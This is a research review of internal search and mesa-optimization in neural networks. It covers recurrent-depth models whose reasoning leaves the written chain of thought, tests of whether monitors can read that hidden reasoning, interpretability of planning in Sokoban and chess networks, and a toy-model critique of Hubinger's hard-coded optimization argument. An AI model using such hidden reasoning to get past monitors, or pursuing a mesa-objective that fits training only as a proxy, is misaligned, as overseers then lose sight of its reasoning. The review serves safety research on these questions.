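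In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models of the time scored lower. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the network updates a hidden vector several times, uses it to revise a draft answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. An observer could decode the draft after each revision, but the hidden vector has no assigned meaning.

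*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. The model used two networks running at different speeds, but analyses cited in *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) suggest that most of its gains came from recurrence rather than this hierarchy.

In September 2026, there were reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, used recurrent depth to save computation, which would leave part of its reasoning out of the written text (Fortune, 2026). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computational depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka,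 a machine-learning writer, argued that repeating layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model would also need to write less down.

Pachocki's figure is not enough to determine how much Astra can do without written reasoning. Depth limits the number of consecutive steps, but a wider or better-trained network can do more in each step. The figure is therefore compatible with the massive increase in this ability that *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* reports.

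Hidden reasoning can sometimes be monitored as effectively as written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. Models that reason in hidden vectors left no written trace for the monitors to read. Translating the vectors into words and training monitors on the translations closed the gap with written reasoning for mathematics but not for question answering.

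### Reading plans from a recurrent network

Researchers have recovered much more from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. Each network has three recurrent layers that each run three times before every move.

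Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied a network whose state assigns 32 numbers per layer to each square of an 8 × 8 board, 6,144 numbers in all. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the numbers at one square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another classifier predicted the agent's own movements. Both were far more accurate than classifiers given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions improved over the extra rounds of computation, as they would if the network were refining a plan.

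To test whether the plan affected behaviour, they altered the state in levels that had a short route and a long one. They added the classifier's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Changes to the last layer made the agent take the long route itself in 98.8% of trials and made it push a box along that route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

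*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a recurrent network's plan predicted its actions about 50 moves ahead. The network sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and training had rewarded this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later identified much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of a network's state, where a channel holds one number for each square, and found 59 that stored planned paths. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means that the plan is to push a box right from there or to move right. Erasing the 59 channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels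 reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend the segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

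The researchers also used this understanding to change the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained separately.

This account is partial because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The network is also unusually easy to inspect because each part of its state corresponds to a square of the board, while a language model's hidden vector has no such map. Geiping and colleagues saw their model's state trace orbits when it processed numbers, but the shape of an orbit does not show which candidates, if any, the model is comparing.

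Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer with goals of its own. The evidence for internal search is strong, because they traced how the network builds, rejects and chooses between paths. Its objective is less clear. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every move, but the path channels do not record a path's length. The network still tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but at least part of this network's objective exists only in how the search runs.

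## Whether explicit search removes the incentive for internal search

The Sokoban network learned to plan in a system with no other planner. A proposal network works alongside a program that already searches, so training might be less likely to produce a second search inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this in 2019, when discussing what they called hard-coded optimization. They suggested that internal search might be less useful if programmers write the search algorithm and the network supplies only the objective, because the network's own optimization then doesn't need to be as strong. Their example was Monte Carlo tree search, the hand-written procedure that the best Go and chess programs of the time used to explore sequences of moves.

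### The steps of the argument

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Picking one candidate out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits.
2. These bits can come from training, from a search inside the network, or from a hand-written search.
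3. Bits from the hand-written search can replace bits from the internal one.
4. Training builds an internal search only if that improves the training score.
5. A hand-written search therefore gives training less reason to build an internal one.

Even if the bits are interchangeable, the conclusion needs another assumption, because a training algorithm that maximises a score keeps every improvement it finds, including gains beyond what a good hand-written search provides.

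### Where training puts its effort

A toy model from the same paper makes the gap visible. Suppose a task has N distinct instances, each needing a completely different policy, and training can apply P bits of optimization in total. Learning to perform x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of them. The rest goes into stored heuristics, and training has to divide it among the N instances. The internal search can work on whichever instance comes up, so it contributes all x bits every time. Training then chooses the x that maximises

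(P − f(x))/N + x

provided that f(x) is no larger than P. Raising x helps until the next bit of internal search would take N bits of training effort to learn.

The paper leaves f unspecified. If f(x) = x² and P = 100, the model gives these results:

| Distinct instances | Best x | Stored heuristics, per instance | Total bits | Total without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
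| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |

Internal search is hardly worth learning when there is one instance, but it provides all of the performance when there are a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that diverse tasks favour internal search, though they warn that the model makes many questionable simplifications. One is that f does not depend on N, which assumes that a search algorithm is equally hard to learn for every kind of task.

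Now add a hand-written search that contributes h bits to every instance:

(P − f(x))/N + x + h

The new term doesn't contain x, so it doesn't change the best x. With ten instances, training builds 5 bits of internal search whether h is 0 or 50. In this model, hard-coded optimization improves performance without changing the incentive for internal search.

### What would make the argument work

The argument can still work if developers stop training once performance is good enough. With ten instances and a required total of 12.5 bits, training without a hand-written search needs P = 100. A hand-written search of 5 bits halves this to 50, but internal search (x) stays at 5 bits because the reduction comes entirely from stored heuristics. Internal search shrinks only once the hand-written search exceeds 7.5 bits. With 1,000 instances and a required total of 10 bits, there are no stored heuristics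 to reduce, so 5 bits of hand-written search lower x from 10 to 5. The argument is therefore strongest for diverse tasks, where internal search was most likely to begin with.

Diminishing returns can also help, but not alone. Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the total bits, so each extra bit adds less than the one before. With ten instances, the best x is still 5, because whatever maximises the total also maximises its logarithm. But if each bit of internal search also lowers the score by 0.04, the best x is 2.6 without a hand-written search and zero with one that supplies 15 bits.

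The two searches might also eliminate the same bad candidates, in which case only the larger of x and h counts towards the total. Internal search adds a net 2.5 bits in the ten-instance case, so any h above 2.5 makes it pointless. This doesn't apply to a sampler that draws independent candidates, because each nat by which the network gets closer to the target shortens the run by the same factor, regardless of the run's length.

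Finally, a loop could reduce N by giving the network a narrower task. Wang, Moore and colleagues' proposal network redraws nine variables given their neighbours and takes no input from the rest of the grid. If this reduced N from 1,000 to 10, the best x would fall from 10 to 5. Hubinger and colleagues similarly recommend restricting the tasks on which AI systems train. However, a task with a small output can still be broad, because even the probability of one variable can depend on every solution of a formula.

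### How far a loop can replace a better network

A sampler that draws n independent candidates supplies at most about log₂ n bits of information. A thousand network calls give about 10 bits and a million give about 20, so it takes a lot of computation for this kind of loop to replace a network that already proposes good candidates. A chain that redraws one variable at a time can do better when the variables are nearly independent. For example, choosing between two values for each of 100 variables supplies up to 100 bits in 100 steps.

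In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training trades off against search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero, in which a network guides a tree search and learns from games against itself. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation could replace about 15 times as much search during play, until the search had shrunk to a single node. Search could also replace training at the same rate. Jones was surprised that training could substitute for search so easily, since search during play has to optimize for only one position while training has to cover all of them. The toy model divides training effort by N for the same reason.

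Returns to search also diminish in Hex. As the search grew from 1 node to 512, a network's playing strength followed an S-shaped curve, and no player can improve on perfect play. Hex therefore has a natural point at which play is good enough, at least on small boards.

These results support the claim that the two sources of performance are interchangeable. They don't show that hand-written search reduces internal search, because Jones measured playing strength and did not examine what the networks computed. Jones also trained every network with the same 64-node search and varied only the search used in evaluation.

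### What the training gradient contains

For a proposal network, we can check directly whether the loop changes what training rewards. As *Attention for Inference Compilation* (2019) shows, the average KL divergence that inference compilation minimises equals a constant plus the average of −log q(x|y), where x is the simulated cause and y the simulated evidence. With a batch of M simulated pairs, the estimated gradient is

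−(1/M) × Σ ∇ log q(x_m|y_m)

The formula contains no acceptance test, importance weights or step count, so every training update would be the same if a developer deleted the sampler and used the network's output directly. *Using probabilistic programs as proposals* (2018) trains proposals by the same objective in an offline phase, before using them in importance sampling or Metropolis-Hastings. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes the equivalent for particle methods, where training on simulated data finishes before the sampler receives real data.

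This training rewards any computation that produces a better proposal. For example, a network that proposes random solutions of the formula (a or b) and (a or c) gets its lowest loss by setting a to true 4/5 of the time. It could do this by recognising a familiar pattern or by counting solutions internally. The loss is the same for both methods, and adding a loop to correct the answer afterwards doesn't change it.

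In some designs, the loop does affect training. *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2015) estimates the gradient from the sampler's own particles instead of simulated pairs. But the objective is still the KL divergence from the posterior, and the best possible network is still one that reproduces the posterior exactly.

A sampling loop can weaken the network's training signal if the loop is part of the loss. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) analyses a loss that draws K candidates from the network, averages their importance weights and takes the logarithm. As K grows, the average approaches the true normalizing constant whatever the network proposes, so the network's influence on the loss disappears. The expected gradient for the proposal network shrinks in proportion to 1/K, but its random noise shrinks only in proportion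 to 1/√K, so going from 1 candidate to 100 makes the signal ten times weaker relative to the noise. In a test on a 20-dimensional Gaussian model, the gradient for a network parameter was about equally likely to be positive or negative when K was large.

This is the closest training comes to the effect Hubinger and colleagues hoped for, but it weakens the pressure towards every kind of improvement, including stored heuristics. Rainforth and colleagues treat it as a defect and propose three algorithms that give the proposal network a stronger signal.

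In AlphaZero, the standard example of hard-coded optimization, explicit search can increase the incentive for internal search rather than remove it. The loss pushes the network's move probabilities towards those that the tree search produced, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains. Training therefore rewards the network for reproducing in one pass what the hand-written search took many passes to find. A network might do this with better heuristics or by looking ahead internally, which some chess networks appear to do.

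### The cost of a weak proposal

Developers also have a financial reason to put more computation inside the network. When a sampler needs about e^L draws, each nat removed from L divides the number of draws by e, or about 2.7. Suppose doubling the computation per call reduces L from 10 nats to 8. The sampler then needs about 3,000 calls instead of 22,000. Each call uses twice as much computation, so the total falls by a factor of e²/2, or about 3.7. Doubling the computation per call reduces the total whenever it lowers L by more than about 0.69 nats.

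The incentive for internal search is stronger if evaluating the target density is slow. If a physical simulation takes 10 minutes per candidate and the network takes one second, making the network 100 times slower lengthens each step by only 16%. Saving 0.16 nats would offset the added time.

This incentive acts on the people who choose the network, since the training loss does not include the sampler's total computation. A deeper network can do more computation per call, but it may learn heuristics instead of search. The incentive also weakens as the proposal improves. At an L of 0.5 nats, even a perfect network would reduce the number of draws by a factor of only 1.6, so doubling the computation per call could not reduce the total.

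### Smaller networks and shorter training

Even if the sampling loop leaves the gradient unchanged, it can still affect which network is trained and for how long. A network has to be accurate by itself if its output goes straight to the user. With 3,000 draws, a user can accept a proposal that is about 8 nats from the target, so the developer can choose a smaller or shallower network for the same final accuracy. A network with only a few layers can't run many rounds of comparison, and unlike a weaker incentive, this limit holds however much training would reward an internal search.

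Hubinger and colleagues argue that limited capacity favours compact policies, and a search algorithm can be very compact. Solving a maze from memory requires storing every turn, whereas a short search program can solve any maze. Reducing the number of parameters could therefore encourage internal search, while reducing the number of consecutive steps should discourage it. By this reasoning, a proposal network should be wide and shallow, unlike a recurrent-depth model, which stores few layers and repeats them many times.

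An explicit loop can also hold the memory that the network would otherwise keep. Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour internal search. If the sampler stores the current state and each call starts afresh, the network has to finish any internal search within one call.

Developers can also stop training early. Albergo and colleagues stopped training one set of their lattice flows when the sampler accepted half of the proposals, which is the "good enough" rule that the toy model requires. Early stopping might prevent internal search in particular, because a search algorithm may bring no benefit until most of its parts exist. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to gradient descent finding a search algorithm at all. But it is only a conjecture that useful heuristics always appear before search. Developers who can afford a better proposal also have the financial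 reason just described to keep training.

A penalty on running time would act on the network more directly, by favouring heuristics learned during training over a search repeated for every case. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Ordinary training includes no such penalty within a fixed network, where a layer takes the same time whether or not the network uses it for search.

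They also call time penalties a "double-edged sword" because, if internal search develops anyway, a penalty favours objectives that are quick to compute, even if they match the intended one only on the training data. For example, a diagnostic network might need less time to predict what a hospital clerk would record than to identify the patient's disease. Inside a sampler with the correct target density, this mistake would distort the proposals, but the acceptance test would correct for it in a long enough run.

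### Whether training favours search at all

All of this matters less if gradient descent rarely produces internal search. Compression is part of the case for expecting it, as in the maze example. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) also gives reasons to expect trained networks to contain a general search that can accept many different goals and break a problem into subproblems. For example, a route planner might get from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding a route to Sacramento.

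The opposing argument is that compression matters little when the amount of computation is fixed. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it is in order, but this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items, so a network with 50 layers could not run it. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already set, so layers used to compare candidates can't also be used to produce a better first guess. On this view, training will probably produce a large collection of heuristics.

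The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. Narrowly, it means evaluating many candidates and returning a good one, but it can also mean any general method for solving new problems, including one that considers a few possibilities and otherwise relies on analogy. A proposal network could therefore search in the broad sense without generating and comparing many candidates. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers know very little about which algorithms networks learn and lack a clear account of what counts as search.

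The Sokoban results show that training can produce search even in the narrow sense. But that network is recurrent and learned to solve a puzzle that requires planning. A single-pass network that proposes diagnoses has fewer steps in which to search, and its task may require less search.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture, draws a distinction that helps to separate these cases. Direct optimization works out a solution afresh for each new problem, as tree search does. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to solutions in advance, then applies it with little computation. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized optimizer only gets better at predicting the kind of solution found in its training data.

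With a language model, developers can optimize directly by generating many answers and keeping those that a reward model scores highly. They can also amortize this selection by using reinforcement learning to train the model to produce high-scoring answers on its first attempt. A sampler with a learned proposal combines the two by running an amortized network inside a direct optimization loop. Millidge thinks advanced AI will most likely be a hybrid that is mostly amortized, because amortization saves so much computation.

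In these terms, the worry about internal search is that training an amortized network could produce a direct optimizer inside it. Millidge thought this would be difficult in current architectures, because a forward pass has a fixed length and lacks the recurrence and branching that tree search requires, but he said he was uncertain. He also cited evidence that language models can solve linear regression problems given in their input, possibly by running something like gradient descent internally. One reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of feed-forward networks is large enough to contain direct optimizers. Another objected that modelling a distribution isn't inherently safe, because almost any behaviour can be described that way.

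Millidge also distinguishes search within one forward pass from search spread over several passes, where earlier outputs carry information to later ones. Limiting the depth of each pass restricts the first kind far more than the second. If a language model writes thousands of tokens before it proposes a scientific theory, it can generate and compare candidates in that text, and a sampler that scores only the finished theory does nothing to discourage that search.

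## Evidence from chess networks and distilled samplers

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, combines a hand-written search with a network that learns to imitate that search, so it is a close test of whether a network learns to look ahead when the program around it already does. Diffusion models provide different evidence, because developers have cut their samplers from many network calls to one.

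### A network trained on its own search

Leela's search builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. The network evaluates each new position once. It gives every legal move a probability, called the policy, and estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing which branch to explore. At each position, the program follows the move with the highest value of

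Q + c × P × √T/(1 + N)

Q is the average result found below the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the move's policy probability, N is the number of visits to it, and T is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. By default, c starts at 1.745.

After 100 visits to other moves, an unvisited move with a policy probability of 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.87. After ten visits to that move, its bonus has fallen to about 0.08, and the search will visit it more only if its results are good. A network that underrates a strong move therefore delays its discovery but doesn't necessarily prevent it, much as a poor proposal slows a sampler. The search has no exact target density, though, because the network also supplies most of the values in Q.

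The developers train the policy by having the engine play itself and recording how often the search visited each move. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, the training target for that move is 75%. The network in the studies below learned from searches guided by an earlier network. Because this training rewards imitating the search, we should expect more internal look-ahead in this network than in an ordinary proposal network.

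### Evidence of look-ahead in one pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without its search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate vector for each of the board's 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether information about a future move was stored at the square where the piece would land.

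They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed, because its look-ahead might have followed some unknown line. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

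The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. To find out where the network stored information about it, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that greatly alters the network's preferred move but barely affects the weaker network.
2. Run the network on both the original and the altered position.
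3. Run it on the original again, but replace the numbers at one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

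The researchers then looked for how this information reached the first move. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, and this network has 360 of them. One head in layer 12 often connected the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

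Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could travel between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, while leaving the move intact. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, this type of intervention reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes what the piece would do after it arrived.

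Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's landing square from the network's internal state, given where the first move landed. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same classifier reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so its accuracy depended mostly on what the trained network had learned. The 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that the network solved and that had a single best line, so it does not estimate how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

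The classifier alone can't rule out a stored pattern that also contains a future move, for example "sacrifice the knight here, then give mate with the rook there". The patching and attention results make this explanation less complete, because they show that separate parts of the network represent the later move, process its consequences and pass information back to the first move. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each position. They found look-ahead but did not show that the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

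### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Classifiers could still predict the fifth move's landing square. Their accuracy on the seventh move was low but above the random-network baseline. The seventh move is the player's fourth and comes after three replies from the opponent. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and some heads mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

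The same head in layer 12 also carried information from later moves, and similar arrangements of landing squares produced similar effects at different points in a line. This could be a reusable look-ahead procedure or a reusable pattern, and Cruz says the experiments cannot determine which.

Cruz tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network must therefore represent something about both continuations. This is closer to search than following a single line, but the network's comparison of the two lines may be very simple. Move probabilities add up to 1, so weakening the case for one move automatically raises the other's probability. The experiment does not show that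 the network generates new candidates after rejecting old ones, as Leela's tree search does.

### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues found many positions in which a correct answer appeared inside the same network and then disappeared. They passed the intermediate state after each layer directly to the part of the network that outputs moves, skipping the remaining layers. Play improved with depth, from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 after the last. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91%.

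They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer gave the correct solution but the final output did not, using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

The network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead. A classifier identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. Cutting the main connection of a head in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 30% of them, compared with 10% when they cut all the head's other connections. Including a second head in the intervention raised the figure from 30% to 44%.

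These percentages are minimums, because information can take other routes. The early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and 77% of the solutions begin with a check, so in some of the remaining cases an intermediate layer may find the answer through that preference alone.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final choice to a learned preference for safe chess moves. To test this, they altered the state after the second-to-last layer so that the network placed less weight on limiting the opponent's threats. The share of 10,000 general puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same change, the network solved 72% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. It also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change did more than restore answers the network had already found. A general push towards aggressive moves may help on puzzles because sacrifices are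 common in them.

### What the tree search repairs

A bad training target could have explained the forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on each of them. The search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the target was right and the network failed to reproduce it.

They then compared two versions of the full engine, one using the normal policy from the final layer and the other using the policy from the second-to-last layer. Both kept the full network's value estimates. The table shows how often each played the correct first move as the search budget grew.

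| Nodes searched | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, second-to-last layer | Solved, final layer | Solved, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers selected the puzzles, since by definition the final layer fails every forgotten puzzle and solves every solved one. The table therefore can't show which policy is better overall. The final layer's much higher Elo rating suggests that its preferences usually help.

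In the lower rows, explicit search corrects the network's mistake, but it needs more computation when the policy gives the right move too little probability. A one-pass player would have made the mistake every time. The results also mean that an auditor cannot conclude that internal search controls the output just because there is evidence of it, or that the network failed to compute the right answer just because the output is wrong.

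### Playing without a tree search

If a network can absorb part of a search, it may be able to replace the search entirely. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine with a hand-written search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, which a single processor would have needed about 24 years to generate. They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimates.

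A program evaluates every legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest predicted value. This takes about 30 evaluations per position, so a small explicit loop remains, but it doesn't search the opponent's replies. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

| System | Tree search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
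|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

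The transformer finished 412 points below its teacher, and adding search to Leela's network gained at least 440 points. The systems differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons within one system are the most informative.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain the result, because almost every game reaches positions absent from the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in that data. This rules out a table of remembered positions, but the network could still apply learned patterns to new positions. Ruoss and colleagues measured only how well the network played, and the same rating could come from internal look-ahead or from very good pattern recognition.

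Later projects have tried to reduce or replace explicit search. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) keeps a shallow search of six half-moves, guided by directions in a learned embedding space of positions, and reports an estimated Elo of 2593. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trains the policy network itself to look ahead. *Chessformer* (2026) distils Leela into a 191-million-parameter network that can play without search. Search remained useful even with this stronger network. When its developers put the network back inside Leela's tree search, the resulting engines finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish in several tournaments.

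In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) continued training the released Chessformer network through self-play with no tree search. A penalty discouraged the network from dropping moves that the original version had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

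Most of the improvement came from puzzles the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of its failures, the solution was already its second choice, and the new training recovered no solution that the original had given a probability below about 0.05. This looks more like reordering existing candidates than learning to search. Without the penalty, training made the network worse at longer combinations, and the typical probability of producing the whole solution to a checkmate in five fell to 7% of its original level. Training on puzzles alone gave the largest gains on puzzles but lowered the network's playing strength by about 260 Elo points, which is another reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of planning.

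### From many denoising steps to one

Developers of diffusion models have gone further in removing an outer loop. In progressive distillation, which Salimans and Ho introduced in 2022, a student network learns to do in one denoising step what its teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so ten rounds would reduce 1,024 steps to one.

Consistency models, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, can turn pure noise into a finished image in one call. A diffusion sampler follows a path from noise to image through many partly noisy versions. A consistency model learns to produce the same finished image from every point on that path, including the pure noise at the start. Developers can train it from an existing diffusion model or from scratch.

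Recent one-step generators do not need a multi-step teacher. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares generated and real images by the averages and covariances of their features, and lower is better. The figures below are for 256 × 256-pixel images, each made in one step.

| Generator | Parameters in generator | FID |
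|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | 676 million | 3.43 |
| Drifting Model L/2 | 463 million | 1.54 |
| W-Flow B/2 | 133 million | 1.52 |
| W-Flow XL | Not given here | 1.29 |

*Improved Mean Flows* (2025) reduced the FID of a smaller MeanFlow network from 6.17 to 4.09 by changing its training objective, label handling and part of its architecture. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), the source of the Drifting Model, also reports an FID of 1.61 for a version that generates pixels directly. That version uses 87 billion arithmetic operations per image, while StyleGAN-XL, an older one-step generator, uses 1,574 billion and has an FID of 2.30. W-Flow, from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), was the best one-step generator on this test when it appeared.

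Extra steps can still help a given network. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) ran a small MeanFlow network with 1 step and with 25, at two settings of guidance, which controls how strongly an image follows its label. With guidance tuned for this network, the extra steps improved the FID from 10.00 to 7.74. With guidance set to 7, they improved it from 113 to 25. The benchmark uses its own test procedure, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

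A low FID is also a much weaker result than a correct posterior. Two distributions with the same feature averages and covariances get a perfect score even if their shapes differ, and losing a type of image that makes up one in a million images would hardly change the score. One-step generators usually don't provide a density for their images, so a program can't correct them with importance weights or an acceptance test.

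### Removing steps and hiding them

A single network call can mean that the repeated steps are gone or that they have moved inside the network. Counting consecutive layers helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a denoiser has 12 layers and the sampler calls it 25 times:

| Design | Network calls | Consecutive layers | Images visible between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampler | 25 | 300 | 24 |
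| Same steps inside a recurrent network | 1 | 300 | 0 |
| One-step generator with 12 layers | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Unlike the recurrent network, which runs its iterations internally, the one-step generator removes most of them, because its 12 layers can't carry out the original 300 one after another. It has to learn a shortcut, although its layers may still refine an answer in a few rounds. The quality score depends only on the finished images, so it can't show whether this refinement happens. Removing steps leaves less room for a long hidden search, but it also removes the intermediate images that an observer could have saved.

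Leela's chess policy network has 15 layers. A search of 800 nodes can require up to 800 network calls, or 12,000 layers, though some calls can run in parallel. A single pass through the network can't reproduce that search, and the look-ahead researchers have found in it so far covers a few moves along one or two lines. Training on the search's output seems to have produced a short, partial form of look-ahead combined with many learned chess preferences.

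### The comparison these experiments leave out

Leela's network learned to look ahead inside an explicit search, so such a search doesn't prevent a network from learning to plan internally. It isn't necessary either, since the Sokoban networks learned to plan without one. Comparing the two cases doesn't show whether adding a search increases or reduces internal planning, because the games, architectures and training methods all differ.

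Miłosz and colleagues come closest by changing the training of one network, but they began with weights already trained using search. They also measured puzzle accuracy and playing strength but did not test how far ahead the network looked. Ruoss and colleagues compared systems with and without search during play, so their results don't show how search during training changes a network's internals.

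A controlled comparison would train two copies of the same network from random weights, one on the visit counts of a tree search and the other on the results of games played without tree search. Researchers would then apply the patching, attention and classifier tests to both, using positions that both solve. They should compare versions of equal playing strength, because a stronger network might look further ahead however it was trained. Cruz's test with two competing lines would help distinguish comparing alternatives from looking ahead along one line.

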